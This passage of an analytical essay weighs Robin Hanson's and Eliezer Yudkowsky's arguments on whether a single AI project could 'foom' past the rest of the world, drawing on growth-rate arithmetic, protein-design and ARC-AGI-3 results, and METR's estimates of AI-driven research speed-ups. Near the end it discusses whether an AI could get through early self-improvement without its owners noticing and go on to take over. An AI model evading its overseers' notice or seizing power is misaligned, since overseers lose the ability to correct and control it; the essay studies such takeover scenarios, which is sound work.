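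The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their target, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had reported a success rate of 19 per cent, though the two figures come from separate experiments. In a second round, OpenAI's models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new sequences bound.

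Hanson's picture fits the first round quite well, since the work used several tools and the specialised ones still did part of it. But the specialised tools may not keep their advantage. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required structural feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, while a newer internal OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7 per cent of its designs against RFdiffusion's 27.8 per cent. Laboratory tests have yet to confirm that lead. If they do, a general learner will have outperformed a specialised module at the task the module was built for. The programs that the model wrote during the work also matter, because a general learner that can make its own specialised tools needs fewer from others.

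ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to general ability. It puts an AI into unfamiliar interactive environments without stating the rules or the goal, so the AI must explore, remember and plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent with the same setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a condition that Faisal (2026) also stresses in *ARC Prize 2026*.

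The newer model gained 7.6 points on the standard setup, and changing the setup added another 29.7. The model's learned content was the same in both runs, so the second gain came from how the surrounding software organised its work. That is architecture in Hanson's sense, and it mattered far more here than his argument suggests. But the new setup was fitted to one company's models, and Hanson could fairly call that another piece of detail that someone had to build.

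## Whether one project could outrun the rest of the world

A general learner makes it easier for its owner to add new skills, but it gives no laboratory a lead if they all have one. In the last two steps of his argument, Hanson claims that most ways of improving software modules cost more than they earn, and that there may be no discovery powerful enough to let one project escape this limit. His companion post from the same summer, "I Still Don't Get Foom", gives his reasons for expecting rivals to keep up.

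### Why Hanson expected rivals to keep up

Hanson used "intelligence" to mean average ability across many mental tasks. He reasoned that a system probably needs thousands of good modules to perform or innovate well across a wide range of tasks. A project would therefore need far better versions of thousands of modules to innovate far better than everyone else. Hanson thought a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could not produce nearly that many.

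People outside the project are also trying as hard as they can to write better software and find better ways of innovating. Hanson accepted that there may be feedback, since better software makes it easier to write more software and can speed up hardware too. But if the feedback helps them nearly as much as it helps the project, the project gains little on them. He said the same of the advantages Bostrom listed for digital minds over brains, because all software has them.

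A project could keep its improvements secret, but Hanson thought the secrecy would lose the project money. A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it and spends the revenue on further work. A secretive project could avoid this loss by selling what its system produces and keeping the system itself private, as a manufacturer sells goods without selling the machines that make them.

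Hanson compared the foom scenario to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000 after hearing that a powerful thing called "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal. That person might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in a city square until everyone bowed. Industry actually took thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places. The comparison explains Hanson's view well, but it assumes that intelligence is spread out like industry, which Yudkowsky denied. It also leaves out how much faster a project could copy a program onto every computer it controls than anyone could duplicate a steelworks.

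Hanson saw one plausible route to a sudden gain, the emulation of human brains. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so the last improvement could be worth far more than the ones before it. He did not think ordinary software had a threshold like that.

### The gap between two growth rates

An invented example, which is not Hanson's, shows what a project would need. Suppose that its capability starts at one thousandth of the rest of the world's combined. To catch up, it must double about ten more times than the world does, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the project doubles every p months and the world every w months, the time to parity is

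t = log₂(1,000) / (1/p − 1/w).

With a project that doubles every month, the results are as follows:

| The rest of the world doubles every | Time to parity |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 10 months |
| 1 year | 11 months |
| 2 months | 20 months |
| 1.1 months | 9 years |
| 1 month | Never |

The project is equally impressive in every row. In the fourth row, it would have to double about 110 times to catch up, multiplying its capability by roughly 10³³, and some physical limit would surely stop it first. The starting share matters much less than the gap between the growth rates. A project that began at a millionth would need only twice as long as one that began at a thousandth.

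Foom in weeks would require much faster growth. To go from a thousandth of the rest of the world's capability to parity in four weeks, a project would have to double its capability about every 2.8 days while the rest of the world barely improved. This example treats capability as a single number that grows at a steady rate. That simplification favors foom by ignoring that a real project might stall, but it also favors Hanson, because a project might take over without matching the world at everything.

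### Building the tool that builds the rest

Making modules is itself a skill, so a system that became good enough at it might make all the other modules. The project would then need one breakthrough instead of thousands. Hanson had anticipated something like this, and doubted that anyone can usefully specialise in innovation as such. He thought a project would have to get better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Deep learning has made his answer much weaker, because one training program now learns many kinds of skill.

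But the reply shows only that the project would improve quickly, which the table shows is not enough. Suppose that a module-building system lets the project double every month while the world doubles every year, and that rivals build an equivalent after six months. By then the project has grown about 45 times relative to the world, from 1/1,000 of its size to about 1/22. That would be a huge commercial success but nowhere near a takeover. With a head start of eleven months, the project would have reached parity. The outcome therefore depends as much on how long the project keeps its secret as on how good the system is.

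A commenter on Hanson's post argued that sudden change often comes from reorganising things people already have. Malcolm McLean's shipping container, for example, used existing ships, trucks and ports to transform trade. This is a fair objection to counting modules, since one new idea can make thousands of old parts more useful. But the container took decades to spread, and it made shipping cheaper for everyone.

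Yudkowsky had tried to make the question of feedback more exact a year earlier. *New report* introduced his technical report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), which is about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A project puts computing power or better algorithms into mental work, the work produces larger, faster or better-designed minds, and those minds do more work. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down the returns it expected from each round, so that people could check which return curves were already inconsistent with history.

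Eliezer Yudkowsky cited fossils showing that hominid brains kept growing, which he took as evidence that extra brain size brought increasing returns in fitness, probably because the brain's wiring was improving as well. He also thought that groups of people are surprisingly inefficient at solving problems together. Garry Kasparov once won a chess match against "the World", a large crowd that chose its moves together. If crowds add so little, the rest of the world combined may be easier to beat than one would expect from its size.

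A reader responded with the example of CERN, the physics laboratory, where thousands of people may spend twenty years on work that no small team could do. The world economy Hanson describes is more like CERN than like a crowd choosing a chess move, because firms do different parts of the work and trade the results.

High returns would not settle the dispute. Hanson had modelled an economy of emulated brains that doubled within months. Yudkowsky noted that the model included nothing smarter than existing humans, so he probably expected even faster growth. But if everyone's growth speeds up equally, the whole economy takes off together. Yudkowsky recognised this and devoted a section of the technical report to whether a foom would be local or global.

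The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey held a view closer to Hanson's. In his *Book review* (2014) of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he called Bostrom's probability of a takeoff within days implausibly high, and complained that Bostrom had hardly checked it against what people know about how brains evolved and how software improves. He added that he and Bostrom disagreed about whether the winner would take all almost entirely because they disagreed about takeoff speed.

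McCluskey worried that a small team might need only modest new insights and go unnoticed. He cited Tim Berners-Lee, who created the World Wide Web while the leading hypertext researchers paid him little attention. The example shows how a small project can surprise experts, but it is a poor precedent for a takeover because Berners-Lee gave the web away and everyone benefited.

In *IABIED*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, McCluskey (2025) applied the point about rivals to defence. He agreed that an AI might eclipse the humanity of 2025 within a few years of becoming superintelligent. But he argued that it would face the humanity of its own time, which would have defences built with AI smarter than any one person. He expected a close call, with a takeoff fast enough to be worrying but slower than foom. In the table's terms, he thought both w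 and p would fall.

### Hanson's later defence

In later years, Hanson mainly argued that innovation rarely comes in a few large lumps. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by AI Impacts, he said that the few most-cited papers in every academic field receive a fairly small share of all citations. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800 also rose fairly smoothly, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Big insights usually need many small ones before they work, which smooths progress further.

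Hanson was willing to call AlphaGo a lump, but thought it was no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of large single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, or of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains.

The citation evidence is weak, because citations measure how much attention researchers pay to an idea, not how much it improves a machine. The locomotives are better evidence, but Hanson's averages also depend on which field he averages over. In 2012 he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own areas had come in the previous twenty years. They said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human level, which implied at least another century. McCluskey points out that Hanson asked people at a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, just when neural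 network researchers, who mostly met elsewhere, were noticing that their work had begun to speed up. The estimate may have been right about the methods those people used, but it was badly wrong about AI.

Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, restated his position a few months after ChatGPT appeared. He expected the world economy to enter a faster mode of growth sometime in the next few centuries, probably because of AI. After a transition of about ten years, it would double every few months. He allowed that a single innovation may have been behind each of the three great jumps in human history, the arrival of humans, farming and industry. But he argued that those were the three biggest innovations ever, and that large parts of the world grew together each time.

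Hanson has also argued that a foom needs a technology that arrives in a large lump, improves abilities broadly, and stays secret within one project for a long time. Each of these properties is rare, so a technology with all three should be much rarer. This argument is better than the one about lumpiness alone, and recent history gives it some support. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was arguably both a lump and a broad improvement, but its inventors at Google published it in 2017, and laboratories across the field now use it.

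The properties may not be independent, though. The more powerful and general a method is, the more reason its discoverer has to hide it.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a LessWrong response from the same month, criticizes the use of historical trends. It compares this to judging the danger of a huge nuclear bomb from the speed of past economic transitions, and favors reasoning from how a technology works. Hanson had objected that a foom requires one project to keep rivals from using its key innovation. The response argues that a superintelligence could build its own highly productive economy, whatever the human economy looked like.

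A commenter, apparently Hanson, answered that this gets the order wrong, because an AI becomes that much smarter than the others only after it has foomed. Its superintelligence therefore cannot explain how it got through the early stages without its owners noticing. This is a strong reply to the claim about a separate economy. Another reader said that owners might miss the early stages anyway, since companies had no reliable measure of dangerous abilities and nothing in place to stop a training run that crossed a limit.

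When pressed for a better basis than uncertainty, the response's author said that designs able to plan almost anything exist and must be simple, because engineering is not a hard problem in the mathematical sense. The author therefore saw no reason to expect a long path to the first such design. This flatly denies irreducible detail, but even a short program may need an enormous amount of data and computing power before it can plan anything.

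### How much AI speeds up AI research

In 2014 nobody could measure whether AI was improving AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, now does so regularly. It gives models many tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long skilled people took to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated this measure for public models in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months on the original chart. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

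The same models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and may take a long time to show. The models' research ability is therefore still uneven, which fits Hanson's picture of separate skills, and a foom through deep insight would depend heavily on the kind of judgment at which they are weaker.

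METR has also studied Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI has sped up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speedup. Newsroom America makes the stronger claim that AI itself doubled the pace. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

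Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains why a doubling doesn't by itself imply an explosion. He divides the feedback into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. He has changed his mind less about the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. Davidson moved strongly towards expecting automated AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion after it.

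A shortage of computing power would also support Hanson's view that one project is unlikely to outrun the rest of the world. If progress depends on chips, a project with a small share of them can't easily make most of the progress.

### Whether one laboratory is pulling away

Almost all of this evidence is about p, the speed of the leading projects, and very little is about the gap between p and w. METR's time horizons track the best public models from several companies, so a shorter doubling time means the frontier is moving faster, regardless of which company leads.

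The time horizons also cover public models only, so a lead could open up inside one laboratory without appearing in them.

A second invented example shows why Anthropic's speed-up has to be compared with its rivals'. Suppose a leader is ahead of its rival by six months of progress at the old pace. If both start working twice as fast, the lead is still six months of old-pace progress, which the rival can now cover in three months. If only the leader speeds up, a year later it is ahead by eighteen months of old-pace progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is consistent with both cases. Mowshowitz considers the estimate consistent with what OpenAI has been reporting about itself, which makes it more likely that both companies have sped up, but METR assessed only Anthropic.

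Hanson's assumptions about secrecy and size have held up less well. He expected teams to sell access to their improvements. AI companies do sell access to their models, but they share much less about how they make them. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that it has useful knowledge its rivals lack.

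AI projects are also larger now than the ones Hanson had in mind. Anthropic's stock market offering in November 2026 was worth about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press article "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever". That is more than the Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation. That money gives one company far more capacity to build thousands of modules than Hanson allowed for. But its main rivals are also very large, and a company of that size doesn't fit the original story of a small project that nobody sees coming.
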